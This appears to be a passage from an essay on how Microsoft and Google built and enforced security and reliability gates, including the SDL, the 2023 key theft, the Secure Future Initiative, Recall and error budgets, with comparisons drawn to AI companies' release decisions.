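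Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described the Windows security push to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four security specialists trained everybody who contributed to Windows, in ten sessions that each filled a 950-seat room. From 1 February the staff worked only on security. They first drew up *threat models*, which set out what an attacker might want from each part of the system and how the attacker might get it. They also reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features they could switch off. A database recorded which developer had signed off each file in Windows. During the push, nobody had to divide their time between features and security, so the conflict in Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model did not arise.

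Sources give different figures for how many people stopped feature work. A USENIX conference slide gives 7,000 programmers, but that figure comes from a newspaper article published two weeks before the push began, so it can only have been a plan. Lipner said in September 2002 that 8,500 people took the training and that the Windows effort involved close to 9,000. A Microsoft press release from April 2003 gives more than 11,000 Windows engineers (Microsoft, 2003), but that total may include people who worked on other products, since thousands of them had the same training. The best figure for Windows is probably Lipner's 8,500 to 9,000, because he helped plan the push and was speaking a few months after it.

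The push took nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million, Gates told customers in an email quoted in InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. Lipner's dates, from 1 February to the end of March, fit this. The press release gives ten weeks, possibly because it also counts the training. For 8,500 engineers, $100 million comes to about $12,000 each, which looks like little more than two months' pay. The total probably excludes any sales lost by shipping late.

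Windows .NET Server, which Microsoft renamed Windows Server 2003, slipped most clearly. Customers were already running a test version when the security push began. In September 2002, long after the push had ended, Lipner still expected the final version late that year, but it went on sale on 24 April 2003. The push therefore cannot explain the whole delay, though Microsoft also added a new security review that winter. The teams for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and several other products stopped feature work for one to two months each, at different times between March and July 2002.

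Worms continued to spread, and Budd acknowledged that Slammer and Blaster, which both struck in 2003, did more damage than the worms of 2001. Microsoft's main response was Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004 that turned on a firewall by default. To finish it, the company moved developers off the next version of Windows, later named Vista, which consumers could not buy until January 2007, more than five years after Windows XP. Security work caused only part of that delay, because the project had serious problems of its own and Microsoft restarted much of the development in 2004. Even so, moving staff from a product customers would pay for to a free update was a stronger test of Gates's rule than the two-month push.

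### From a memo to a procedure

Stopping all feature work was an emergency measure. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) admitted that the security pushes did in a few weeks what should have been done throughout a project, and that they would have been much harder without active support from top management. Microsoft needed a process that would still work when Gates was busy with other things. Lipner recalled in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the company's senior leaders approved the Security Development Lifecycle in about 2004.

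The SDL added security work to each stage of a project.

| Stage | Security work |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The central security team assigns an adviser, who helps the product team plan its security milestones |
| Design | The product team builds threat models and plans a defence against each threat |
| Implementation | Developers follow secure coding rules, run tools that look for flaws, and review code |
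| Verification | The team holds a security push while customers test the software |
| Release | The central team carries out a Final Security Review |
| After release | Staff trace the causes of newly reported flaws and change the SDL if necessary |

Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered threat modelling the most valuable step, although bug counts understate its effect because it prevents some flaws from being written. They thought much less of hiring people to attack the finished product. If an attack found many flaws just before release, the earlier steps had failed, and the product team had to return to those steps as well as fix the flaws. An AI company that relies mainly on attacking a finished model in the weeks before launch is using the method they trusted least.

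The SDL was mandatory for software that handled personal information, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Howard told Naraine that the requirement covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped (*Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, 2005). The exceptions were programs such as the "Magic School Bus" games for young children.

Product managers reasonably worried that the security staff would keep adding requirements until no product could ship on schedule. Microsoft's published guidance addressed this worry. New requirements took effect every six months, and the security team announced them three months ahead. A product normally had to meet the requirements in force on the day it registered for review, though it could not ship under rules more than a year out of date. The security team could still add a requirement at any time if a serious new threat appeared.

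The Secure Windows Initiative team, which had once only given advice, became the central security team. It wrote the rules, trained engineers and reviewed finished products. Microsoft kept it small compared with the engineering staff so that product teams would remain responsible for their own software. The central team's advisers, known inside Microsoft as "security buddies", worked with a product team from the first plans to the release. Unlike security champions, they did not answer to the product team's manager. An adviser could warn managers that the security work was falling behind while there was still time to act.

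Lipner later wrote, in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, that the SDL succeeded largely because its team concentrated on enabling developers to write secure software. Howard put more weight on executive support. Asked why the SDL had worked, he named education and the support of executives in *How Do They Do It?*, and called the commitment of Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, critical. The two explanations are compatible, because developers could get useful help from an adviser and also knew there would be consequences if they ignored it.

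### Who could refuse a release

The Final Security Review was a release gate. Reviewers from the central team checked the threat models and the results of the security tools. They also rechecked the bugs that the product team had decided not to fix, in case any were security flaws. In 2005 Microsoft held the review two to six months before the software was complete. By 2012 its guidance advised starting four to six weeks before release.

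Microsoft's *Phase 5*, part of that guidance, set out the possible results. If the team had fixed every problem, the adviser certified the product. If the team had not met a requirement, it could agree on a compromise with the adviser, who then recorded the exception, and the team had to correct the problem in the next release. If they could not agree, the adviser could not approve the product, and only higher management could allow its release.

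Suppose a team had promised a product for June, and its adviser found in May that an old component failed a required test. Replacing the component would take until August. The team could ask for an exception, which the adviser would grant only if the overall risk was tolerable. If the adviser refused, the two sides would write a joint report on the risk and the business reasons for shipping anyway. The report would normally go to the executive in charge of the product's business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company.

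So a relatively junior adviser could block a release, but only until senior management took up the case. Microsoft did not specify in the guidance which executive would prevail if they disagreed. The procedure made it harder to ship an insecure product quietly, because the business executive and someone not responsible for the launch date both had to see a written account of the danger. Falsely claiming that a product had passed, or that the SDL did not apply to it, counted as an immediate failure and was escalated directly to the same level of management.

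The rule that exceptions be corrected in the next release also guarded against the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, because a waiver that expires is less likely to become a standard. This protection depends on somebody refusing to renew the waiver, and a team that is late with one release may well be late with the next.

The clearest published example of a security review changing a valuable product predates the SDL as formal policy. Lipner and Howard reported that the first Final Security Review had a significant effect on the default settings of Windows Server 2003. Microsoft disabled more than 20 services or reduced their privileges, and shipped the product with IIS switched off. This was a commercial concession, because Microsoft had previously switched on any feature that a customer might conceivably want.

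### Did the software get safer?

Microsoft measured its progress mainly by counting security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes flaws. Howard gave these figures in a 2004 post on a Microsoft blog:

| Product | Period compared | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
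| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures cover only bulletins rated critical or important. Lipner and Howard charted similar comparisons in their 2005 paper, over somewhat different periods, and said it was too early to make conclusive claims. Naraine gave their totals as 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for the newer system. These can't simply extend the earlier count, because the paper covered the first year after release, and it is hard to believe that Microsoft issued another 22 serious bulletins for Windows 2000 in the last 45 days of that year. The company must have changed how it counted. By either method, the newer system had fewer than half as many bulletins as the old one.

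Chance alone is a poor explanation for the Windows result. If the true rate had not changed and the bulletins were independent, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 9 would occur about once in 100,000 comparisons. The Exchange figures are much weaker evidence, since a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the later products had an advantage even without the security push. Before the service packs, researchers had spent many months finding flaws in SQL Server and Exchange, and Microsoft had fixed them, leaving fewer easy ones to find. Windows Server 2003 likewise inherited code that outsiders had been examining for three years. The periods are also short for server software, which companies install slowly and keep for a long time.

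Critics also distrusted the severity ratings, because Microsoft had used a different scale when it released Windows 2000. In Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), Howard replied that staff had rated the old bulletins again under the new rules. That removes the obvious inconsistency, but the staff worked for a company that wanted a good result. Counting bulletins can also understate the number of flaws, since one bulletin can cover several. In late 2003 Microsoft began to publish its fixes together once a month, which may have encouraged it to combine more of them in a single bulletin.

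The new default settings also complicate the count. A flaw in a service that is switched off endangers fewer customers, so it may get a lower rating and drop out of the "critical or important" total without anyone having improved the code. Lipner acknowledged this in Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), where he credited the improvement to both better code and fewer openings for attackers. Customers who needed the service switched on benefited only from any improvements in the code. IIS, the target of Code Red, did well even allowing for this. Microsoft had completely redesigned it, and in two years issued one bulletin for the new version, for a component that was not installed by default.

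Fewer bulletins can also mean that fewer people were looking for flaws. Lipner told eWeek in 2005 that the SDL had "driven security researchers to look elsewhere", and offered this as evidence of success. It might be, if they left because flaws had become hard to find, but after they left, the bulletin count would stay low whether or not the code kept improving. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* covered a dispute in which Pete Lindstrom, a security analyst, questioned using publicly discovered flaws to judge the SDL.

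When outsiders reported a flaw in an old product, Microsoft staff checked whether the same attack worked on the version still in development. This was a better test because it did not depend on how many people were looking at each version. Lipner and Howard said that the new versions blocked a growing number of these attacks, but gave no figures. Howard separately claimed that products made under the SDL had 50% to 60% fewer security defects. An improvement of about that size is plausible for the early products, but nearly all the evidence for it came from Microsoft.

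The number of security bulletins Microsoft issued each year did not track the harm from attacks. Microsoft issued 72 bulletins in 2002, but no worm that year reached the scale of Code Red, and a long-time observer of the company called the year "incredibly quiet" in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). In 2003 the number of bulletins fell to 51, but the Slammer and Blaster worms struck. Customers were still running a great deal of software from before the memo. Even an effective programme can take years to reduce harm if people keep using the old product.

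### Schneier's tests

Bruce Schneier, a security expert and long-standing critic of Microsoft, told Fisher (2002), in *Microsofts About-Face*, that it was hard to take the company's announcements seriously, but that it would be "a sea change" if Gates could carry out the memo's plan. A week later, he published a list of changes by which outsiders could judge the company, in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002).

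Within 15 months, Microsoft had made some of the changes Schneier asked for. He wanted products to have as few features as possible switched on, and server programs to run without full control of the machine. Windows Server 2003 made substantial progress on both. He also wanted unneeded features left out, since a disabled feature might get switched on again. Microsoft removed one such feature from the server version but kept several older ones, disabled, because customers still depended on them.

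Other changes took much longer. Schneier had urged Microsoft to reward independent researchers who found flaws. The company held its first conference with outside researchers in 2005 and started its award programme in 2011, nine years after the memo. By 2022 it had paid out more than $40 million. Schneier also wanted Microsoft to drop its plans for automatic updates until they were secure and reliable. Microsoft did well to press on with them, because such updates became one of the main ways of protecting ordinary users.

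Twenty years after the memo, James Forshaw, an outside researcher who won one of Microsoft's early awards, said exploitable flaws had become harder to find, but there were more places to look for them. Schneier's doubts were reasonable in January 2002, when Microsoft had already broken similar promises twice. The later record shows the company meant this one, though it fell well short of Gates's hope that customers would eventually never have to worry about security.

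### The memo, the worms and the market

People who worked on security at Microsoft tend to give the memo a great deal of credit. Budd wrote that it ended resistance from product groups, and Lipner said that security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the wider initiative. Both saw the changes firsthand, but their accounts may be biased because they were describing the high point of their own careers.

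The order of events suggests that the memo sped up a change that had already started. The .NET team stopped work to fix security flaws in late 2001, before Gates wrote the memo. In December, Lipner's team planned the Windows push and got approval from fairly senior managers. Howard remembered feeling a change in the company after the worms. Gates expanded the effort to many more product groups. A respected team might have persuaded one group to stop for a few weeks, but it probably could not have stopped nearly all of them within six months.

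Customers probably had the most influence over Microsoft where they had a choice. Microsoft dominated desktop computing, but a company tired of worms could run its website on free software such as Apache. Businesses could also do without .NET, which was new, and Gates based his argument for security on the risk that they would refuse it.

Microsoft's dominance also made the delays easier to bear. Budd estimated that its security teams were responsible for protecting about 90% of the people on the internet. Few of those people would abandon Windows because the next version was late. The push cost $100 million, less than half a percent of that year's revenue of about $28 billion. An AI company whose rivals are a few months behind can't count on its customers to wait in the same way. Microsoft's experience shows that a very profitable company can put security ahead of a launch date after a public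 humiliation, but it is much weaker evidence about a company in a close race that has not yet had a disaster.

### The end of the Trustworthy Computing group

The SDL continued after Gates ended his daily involvement in the company in 2008. Microsoft published *Trustworthy Computing at 10* for the memo's anniversary in 2012. In it, Scott Charney, the head of the Trustworthy Computing group, promised another decade of the same commitment, but the group lasted less than three more years.

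In September 2014 Microsoft laid off about 2,100 people under a plan to cut 18,000 jobs. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reported that the company had effectively shut down its Trustworthy Computing group. An undisclosed number of the group's staff lost their jobs. The remaining engineers moved to the Cloud and Enterprise division under Scott Guthrie, and the policy staff moved to Legal and Corporate Affairs under Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff* and Infosecurity Magazine's *End of an Icon*.

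Charney's team kept its company-wide responsibility for the SDL, so the release gate formally remained. But the people who ran it now worked in a division that had its own products to ship. The Columbia board had warned NASA against this kind of arrangement. After serious breaches of Microsoft's cloud services years later, the question of the team's independence looked more important than it had in 2014.

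In Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014), Charney said he was the architect of the changes and denied that the company was losing its commitment to security. Microsoft had created the SDL when it released boxed products about every three years, and Charney argued that the SDL's processes were no longer sufficient for cloud services that engineers changed and tested while customers were using them. He thought some central oversight was still necessary, but that moving security staff closer to the engineers would let Microsoft make decisions faster. He also wanted support that was "more lean and efficient", a goal that is hard to separate from the layoffs that accompanied the changes.

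## Microsoft from 2014: how security slipped and what the second programme changed

Andrew Harris, a security specialist, joined Microsoft in 2014, the year the company broke up its Trustworthy Computing group. He spent several years trying to persuade Microsoft to fix a dangerous flaw. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published his account in June 2024. Two months earlier, a government board had found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The SDL was mandatory throughout these years.

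### A warning with no release to stop

While investigating a break-in at a technology company in 2016, Harris began to study a Microsoft product that let employees sign in once and use all their work programs. He found that an intruder who had taken over the right server in a customer's own network could pose as any employee in its cloud services and leave almost no trace.

Harris reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server, which they considered the relevant "security boundary." The center had no formal definition of that term at the time.

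Harris then proposed that the product's managers tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature as a stopgap. By Harris's account, one manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers. He said the manager also objected that the change would inconvenience federal employees while Microsoft was pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars, and would remove an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign in twice. Harris recalled the manager calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

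In late 2017, the security company CyberArk published the technique, which removed most of the reason to worry about alerting attackers. Microsoft still did not change its position, and Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian state hackers had entered American government networks, many through tampered updates to SolarWinds software. Some of the hackers had used the flaw to reach cloud email and files. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years before.

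Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. A spokesperson said its assessment had gone through several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk's experience partly supports this, since researchers from other companies had asked what the big deal was. Brad Smith, by then Microsoft's president, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then (nine cases).

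The evidence for the commercial motive is mostly Harris's memory of private conversations, and he now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor. Three colleagues remembered him complaining about the decision at the time, so he is unlikely to have invented the story later, but they had heard only his side. The managers did not return ProPublica's calls.

An SDL adviser could force a dispute up to senior executives by withholding a release, but Harris could not, because the product was already on sale. He told ProPublica there was "no place to go" with the dispute. He appealed to his superiors, who sent him back to the response center.

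### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers got in using a stolen signing key. Microsoft's systems used this secret code to confirm that somebody had signed in.

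The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had automated key replacement for business accounts but not yet for consumer ones, and no alert warned staff that an old key was still active. A second mistake let a consumer key open business and government mailboxes.

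This resembles the capability trap that Repenning and Sterman described. Another outage would have annoyed customers immediately, while an old key caused no visible trouble for two years. Automating the process would have removed the dilemma, but that would have taken engineers' time.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It could do so because its premium licence included more detailed activity logs. The board said Microsoft and other cloud companies should stop charging extra for such logs. After the SolarWinds attacks, Microsoft had similarly put a way of detecting the sign-in attack into a paid product. Gates's memo had treated security as competing with features. By the 2020s Microsoft also sold security, which gave it a reason to leave some protection out of the basic product.

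The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised the company for leaving a mistaken explanation of the theft on its website for six months, including four months after Microsoft had admitted the mistake to the board. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

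The board quoted Gates's memo and said Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It recommended that the company's leaders consider giving new features a lower priority across its cloud services and other products until security had substantially improved, so that feature and security work would not compete for the same resources. The board could not enforce the recommendation. Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

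### Why the earlier safeguards weakened

Changed incentives are the best-supported explanation for why security slipped. Former staff of the response center told ProPublica that product groups listened to them more after the 2002 memo, but that this influence faded. Product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features. Nate Warfield, who joined the center in 2016, said people in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, were promoted for launching something new, not for fixing security bugs.

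Microsoft probably rewarded new features in 2002 as well, but it dominated desktop software then, so it had much less to fear from delay. In the cloud it was far behind Amazon, and Satya Nadella, who became chief executive in 2014, had staked the company's future on catching up. Nick DiCola, one of Harris's bosses, said that customers tend to keep buying the product they choose first, so teams felt they had to win early. AI companies are in a position much closer to Azure's than to Windows'.

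The move to the cloud also contributed because, as Charney had rightly said, the SDL fitted it poorly. A review before release can't catch a key that becomes dangerous with age. But other cloud providers managed their keys better, so the move doesn't excuse Microsoft's failures. The mistake that let consumer keys open business accounts came from a design change, the kind of problem threat modelling should find.

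The evidence on reorganisation is circumstantial. By the time Harris appealed to his superiors, the executive who oversaw the response center also ran security for Azure, so he worked for the business that a public warning might have hurt. Harris might have had a better hearing if the center had reported to someone outside that business. But the center had turned him down before the product managers did, and a more independent center with the same idea of a security boundary might have turned him down too.

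The loss of central staff in 2014 is even harder to blame. Former employees called the response center "perennially understaffed", with hundreds or thousands of reports arriving each month, and one said the workload trained people to look for reasons not to fix things. But in 2007, when Trustworthy Computing was still intact, *Popular Science* had already named the center's work among the worst jobs in science.

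### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft began its second programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. Nadella (2024), in *Prioritizing security above all else*, told employees who had to choose between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." He said this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or support for older systems. Like Gates, he did not name anyone who could refuse a release.

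Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is roughly 20 times the labour of the 2002 Windows security push, though the figure may include many people who spent only a small part of each week on security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* dismissed the claim that this was the largest security effort in history because, unlike in 2002, Microsoft had not halted development of its main software platforms. Engineers who divided their time therefore still had to choose between security and feature work, a choice the 2002 halt had removed.

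Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers for its product groups. In its reply to the board's recommendations, Microsoft (2024) described weekly oversight by the company's top executives and a governing body made up of these deputies. The deputies work close to the engineers, as the SDL's "security buddies" did. Their independence depends largely on whether the central security chief or the head of the product group controls their careers.

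Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company also had a central register of security risks by July 2026. A register makes it harder for a product group to keep a known danger to itself, but only if someone agrees to list it, and the response center might well have left Harris's flaw off.

Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review to change what employees gained from working on it. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* quoted a memo in which Kathleen Hogan, the head of personnel, said this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". Managers may still find checklist items easier to judge than other security work. More than 99% of full-time employees had completed the mandatory training by July 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many postponed a feature to fix a flaw, or how doing so affected their careers.

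### How much of an executive's pay depends on security

Nadella had also promised to base part of senior executives' pay on progress in security. The first visible effect came in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, when he asked the board's compensation committee to reduce his cash bonus because of the cyberattacks (Pringle, 2024). He received a bonus of $5.2 million, less than half what he would otherwise have got, according to Quartz. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million.

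Microsoft made security a formal part of top executives' bonuses the following year. According to its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), financial targets determined 70% of Nadella's cash bonus and 50% of the other top executives'. The rest depended on a judgement of their performance in three categories, one of which was security. The independent members of the board judged Nadella, after considering his self-evaluation among other things, and the compensation committee judged the other executives, without a vote from any outside security body.

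The pay that depended on security was small compared with the rewards for growth. In fiscal 2025 Nadella received $96.5 million, including more than $84 million in shares and over $9.5 million in cash incentives (Coacci, 2025). Thirty per cent of that cash is about $2.9 million. Even if security had decided that whole $2.9 million and the other two categories had counted for nothing, it would have determined about 3% of his pay.

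Every core measure for the performance shares was a form of revenue growth, adjusted for how Microsoft's share price and dividends compared with those of other large companies. Azure and related cloud services had a weight of 35%, or about $29 million of the $84 million in shares. Azure's growth therefore counted at least ten times as much as security. Even Xbox content had a weight of 15%. When Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributed the fall to weaker Xbox revenue.

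Security is so hard to measure that a bigger bonus for it might not help. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests weakening the reward for growth instead, but Microsoft left that reward almost unchanged.

### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, 17 days after Nadella's instruction. It was the most prominent feature of a new line of PCs designed for AI. Recall would save a picture of the user's screen every few seconds so that the user could search the pictures later, for example to find a half-remembered web page. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default when the computers went on sale on 18 June.

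Outside researchers soon obtained early versions. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that Recall kept the text from these pictures in an ordinary database. Malicious software running under the user's account could copy the database and get months of private messages and financial details at once.

Microsoft first defended Recall. On 7 June it said that the feature would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that it would add encryption and an identity check. On 13 June, the day Smith testified to Congress about the 2023 intrusion, the company removed Recall from the launch. It then rebuilt the feature to keep the data encrypted until the user confirmed their identity, and to let people uninstall it. Volunteers began testing the new version in November, and Microsoft released it generally on 25 April 2025, ten months late.

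Recall is better evidence that outside critics could stop a launch than that Microsoft's own staff could. Nadella's rule failed where it should have been easiest to apply. Asking what malicious software could do with a new store of private data is basic threat modelling, which the SDL had required for two decades. Either nobody inside Microsoft asked, or somebody did and the launch plan went ahead anyway. After outsiders exposed the problem, the company gave up a valuable launch date in the middle of the AI race, and the later version was much safer. Its executives may have been following the new rule, or they may have wanted to end three weeks of terrible publicity before a hearing in Congress.

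The delay was also less disruptive than it looks, because the new computers went on sale on time without Recall. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model usually can't remove it as easily. Some critics remained unconvinced by the rebuilt Recall, and in May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking it from capturing users' conversations.

### Progress reports and new break-ins

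The initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) said three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, the other ten were in none of these groups more than two and a half years after the programme began.

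Microsoft published more detailed figures the same month:

| Measure | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pairs of users and devices protected by sign-in methods that resist fake login pages | 99.97% |
| Resources no longer open to public access | more than 732,000 |
| Unused apps removed | 1.4 million |
| Software build systems that cannot fetch components from unapproved sources | 83% |

These are good reasons to believe the work continued after the publicity faded. Removing an unused app closes a possible way in, whatever the company's motives for reporting it. But Microsoft chose the measures and set the targets, and most of the figures measure work done rather than harm avoided. High coverage can also mislead when an attacker needs only one gap. In the intrusion Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, Russian hackers got in through an old test account that had no second sign-in check.

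Serious problems have continued. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had issued an incomplete fix earlier that month, and the attackers got into hundreds of organisations before the company released a better one. Their victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons and which the SolarWinds hackers had also reached. Much of SharePoint's code is older than the initiative, so the attacks don't prove that newly written software was no safer, though the incomplete fix is harder to excuse.

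The same month, Dirk-jan Mollema, an independent researcher, reported a flaw in Microsoft's cloud sign-in system that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's accounts. An old component failed to check which customer a sign-in token came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days, a far better response than Harris had received, and found no sign that anyone had abused it. But the mistake was similar to the one that had let attackers open government mailboxes with a consumer key two years earlier, and it was in the part of the business that Microsoft had promised to protect first under the initiative.

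Nadella still runs Microsoft, so the programme has not yet been tested by a change of chief executive. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had judged Microsoft, before they could check whether the company had carried out the overhaul.

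## DevSecOps and error budgets: safety checks in software that is released every day

Even the later version of Microsoft's Final Security Review started four to six weeks before a release. A team that releases every working day would release 20 to 30 versions in that time, so its reviewers would finish reviewing a version that customers had stopped using weeks earlier.

*Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (Rajapakse et al., 2021) reviews 54 studies of how companies have tried to secure software that changes this quickly. Manual reviews at the end of a project are too slow for frequent releases, so DevSecOps reviews every change to the code. Automated tools do most of the checking, often within minutes, and the developer who wrote the code deals with the results. Some security work, such as threat modelling, is hard to automate.

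### One code change, from the editor to the customer

Suppose a developer at an online shop writes a feature that lets customers download their old invoices. The developer opens a *merge request* (also called a pull request), a request to add the new code to the shared version that goes to customers. This starts a *pipeline*, a series of programs that build the software and test it. One program, a *static scanner*, reads the code without running it and looks for patterns that attackers can exploit. Another checks for known flaws in the outside libraries that the code uses.

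The scanner finds that the new code passes whatever a customer types straight to the database, which would let an attacker read other people's invoices. The company blocks any merge with a serious warning, so the developer fixes the code that afternoon before merging it.

The library check then finds a serious flaw in the library that creates the invoice files, and nobody has published a fix yet. The security team grants a 30-day waiver because the flaw is in a function the shop doesn't use. Microsoft required product teams to correct an exception in the next release, but this team's next release is tomorrow, so the waiver has an expiry date instead. After 30 days the pipeline blocks merges again until somebody updates the library or signs a new waiver, so a forgotten waiver doesn't stay in force for years, as it might on a paper list. The security team can still renew the waiver every month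 out of habit.

A colleague who knows the invoicing code also reads the change and notices that a customer could edit the invoice number in the web address and download somebody else's invoice. Scanners often miss this kind of mistake because the code is valid, and only someone who knows who owns each invoice can see the problem. After the developer fixes it, the company releases the feature to 1% of customers and withdraws it automatically if errors rise.

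Blocking rules last only if developers believe the warnings. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on static scanners and found that the most common complaint was false positives, warnings about flaws that don't exist. Suppose a scanner produces 20 warnings a week, 18 of them false, and each takes half an hour to investigate. The team spends nine of its ten hours of investigation on false warnings, and will soon want the scanner to report problems without blocking anything. The company could limit blocking to the kinds of warning that are nearly always right, but it would then let some real flaws through.

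Convenience also matters. Wadhams built a system that filed each scanner warning as a task in the tracker developers already used. Developers at the organisation that tried it said it made them more willing to use the scanner.

### Security champions with and without time

When developers run the security tests themselves, the security team's job changes. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which drew on practitioners' webinars, describes security teams that set the rules and track whether security is improving, and security champions who pass knowledge between these teams and the developers.

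SAFECode's *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions* describes a team at a member company that scanned its software once at the end of the production cycle, passed, and delivered it. After a security champion joined, the team recognised that a single scan was not enough and began choosing better components. SAFECode is an industry body that promotes the champion role, so this is only an encouraging anecdote.

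A security champion with a full load of feature work is like Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, who has two tasks but is measured on only one. The UK Health Security Agency tries to prevent this. Its *Security champions* (2025) requires teams to give champions time and access to training, and rates a team amber instead of green if its champion is "named but not actively involved".

*Facilitating Security Champions in software projects*, a survey of 73 champions at a large Norwegian software company, found notable differences in their tasks and motivations, so readers can infer little about what a champion does from the job title alone. There is also little research on whether champions make software safer. Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues point out in *Security Champions Without Support* that few studies have looked at security measures for developers inside real organisations.

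### Google's error budget

A pipeline checks one change at a time, so a service can become steadily less reliable even though every change passed. Google's error budget addresses the combined effect of those changes. Ben Treynor Sloss founded the group of specialist engineers who keep Google's services running. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that Sloss started from the idea that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything. Each further improvement takes far more effort than the last and benefits users less.

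Google's engineers therefore agree on a lower target with the people responsible for the product. With a target of 99.9%, the service may fail for 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day period.

| Day | What happens | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A faulty release takes the service down for 12 minutes | 12 | 31.2 |
| 11 | Half of all requests fail for 40 minutes | 20 | 11.2 |
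| 19 | Another release takes the service down for 15 minutes | 15 | −3.8 |
| 34 | The failure on day 4 is now more than 30 days old and no longer counts | 0 | 8.2 |

Feature releases stop on day 19 and resume on day 34.

Without the rule, the engineers would have to persuade a product manager on day 19 that the next release was too risky. They would probably fail, because most releases cause no trouble and the manager could point to customers waiting for the feature. With the rule, nobody has to prove anything about the next release. The manager agreed to the target before anyone knew which feature it would delay, so had little reason to argue for a lax target.

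An error budget also gives the people who want to launch a reason to be careful. If a developer skips tests to save two days, the team may lose two weeks of releases. In return, while some budget remains, the reliability engineers have no grounds for delaying a release just because it makes them nervous.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows how Google writes such a rule, using an imaginary game service. If the service exceeds its error budget for the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and give top priority to at least one action that addresses the cause. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, which explains why stopping changes helps. He says the policy gives teams permission to concentrate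 on reliability and is not a punishment.

### Ways round the rule

The simplest way to escape a freeze is to lower the target. If the team in the example lowered its target from 99.9% to 99.5% on day 19, its budget would rise to 216 minutes. It would have used 47 of them and could release again that afternoon. A lower target is sometimes right because users don't notice the difference. A company can allow such changes without letting teams use them to escape a freeze if it applies a new target only from the next period.

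Exceptions are harder to police because many are reasonable. Thurgood's policy lets a team keep working on features if a company-wide network fault caused the outage, or if the monitoring system counted errors that affected no users. A team that badly wants to launch will look for such an explanation, and it can also describe a new feature as a security fix. Disputes go to the chief technology officer, who may want the launch as much as the team does. There seem to be no published figures on how often teams get around their budgets in these ways.

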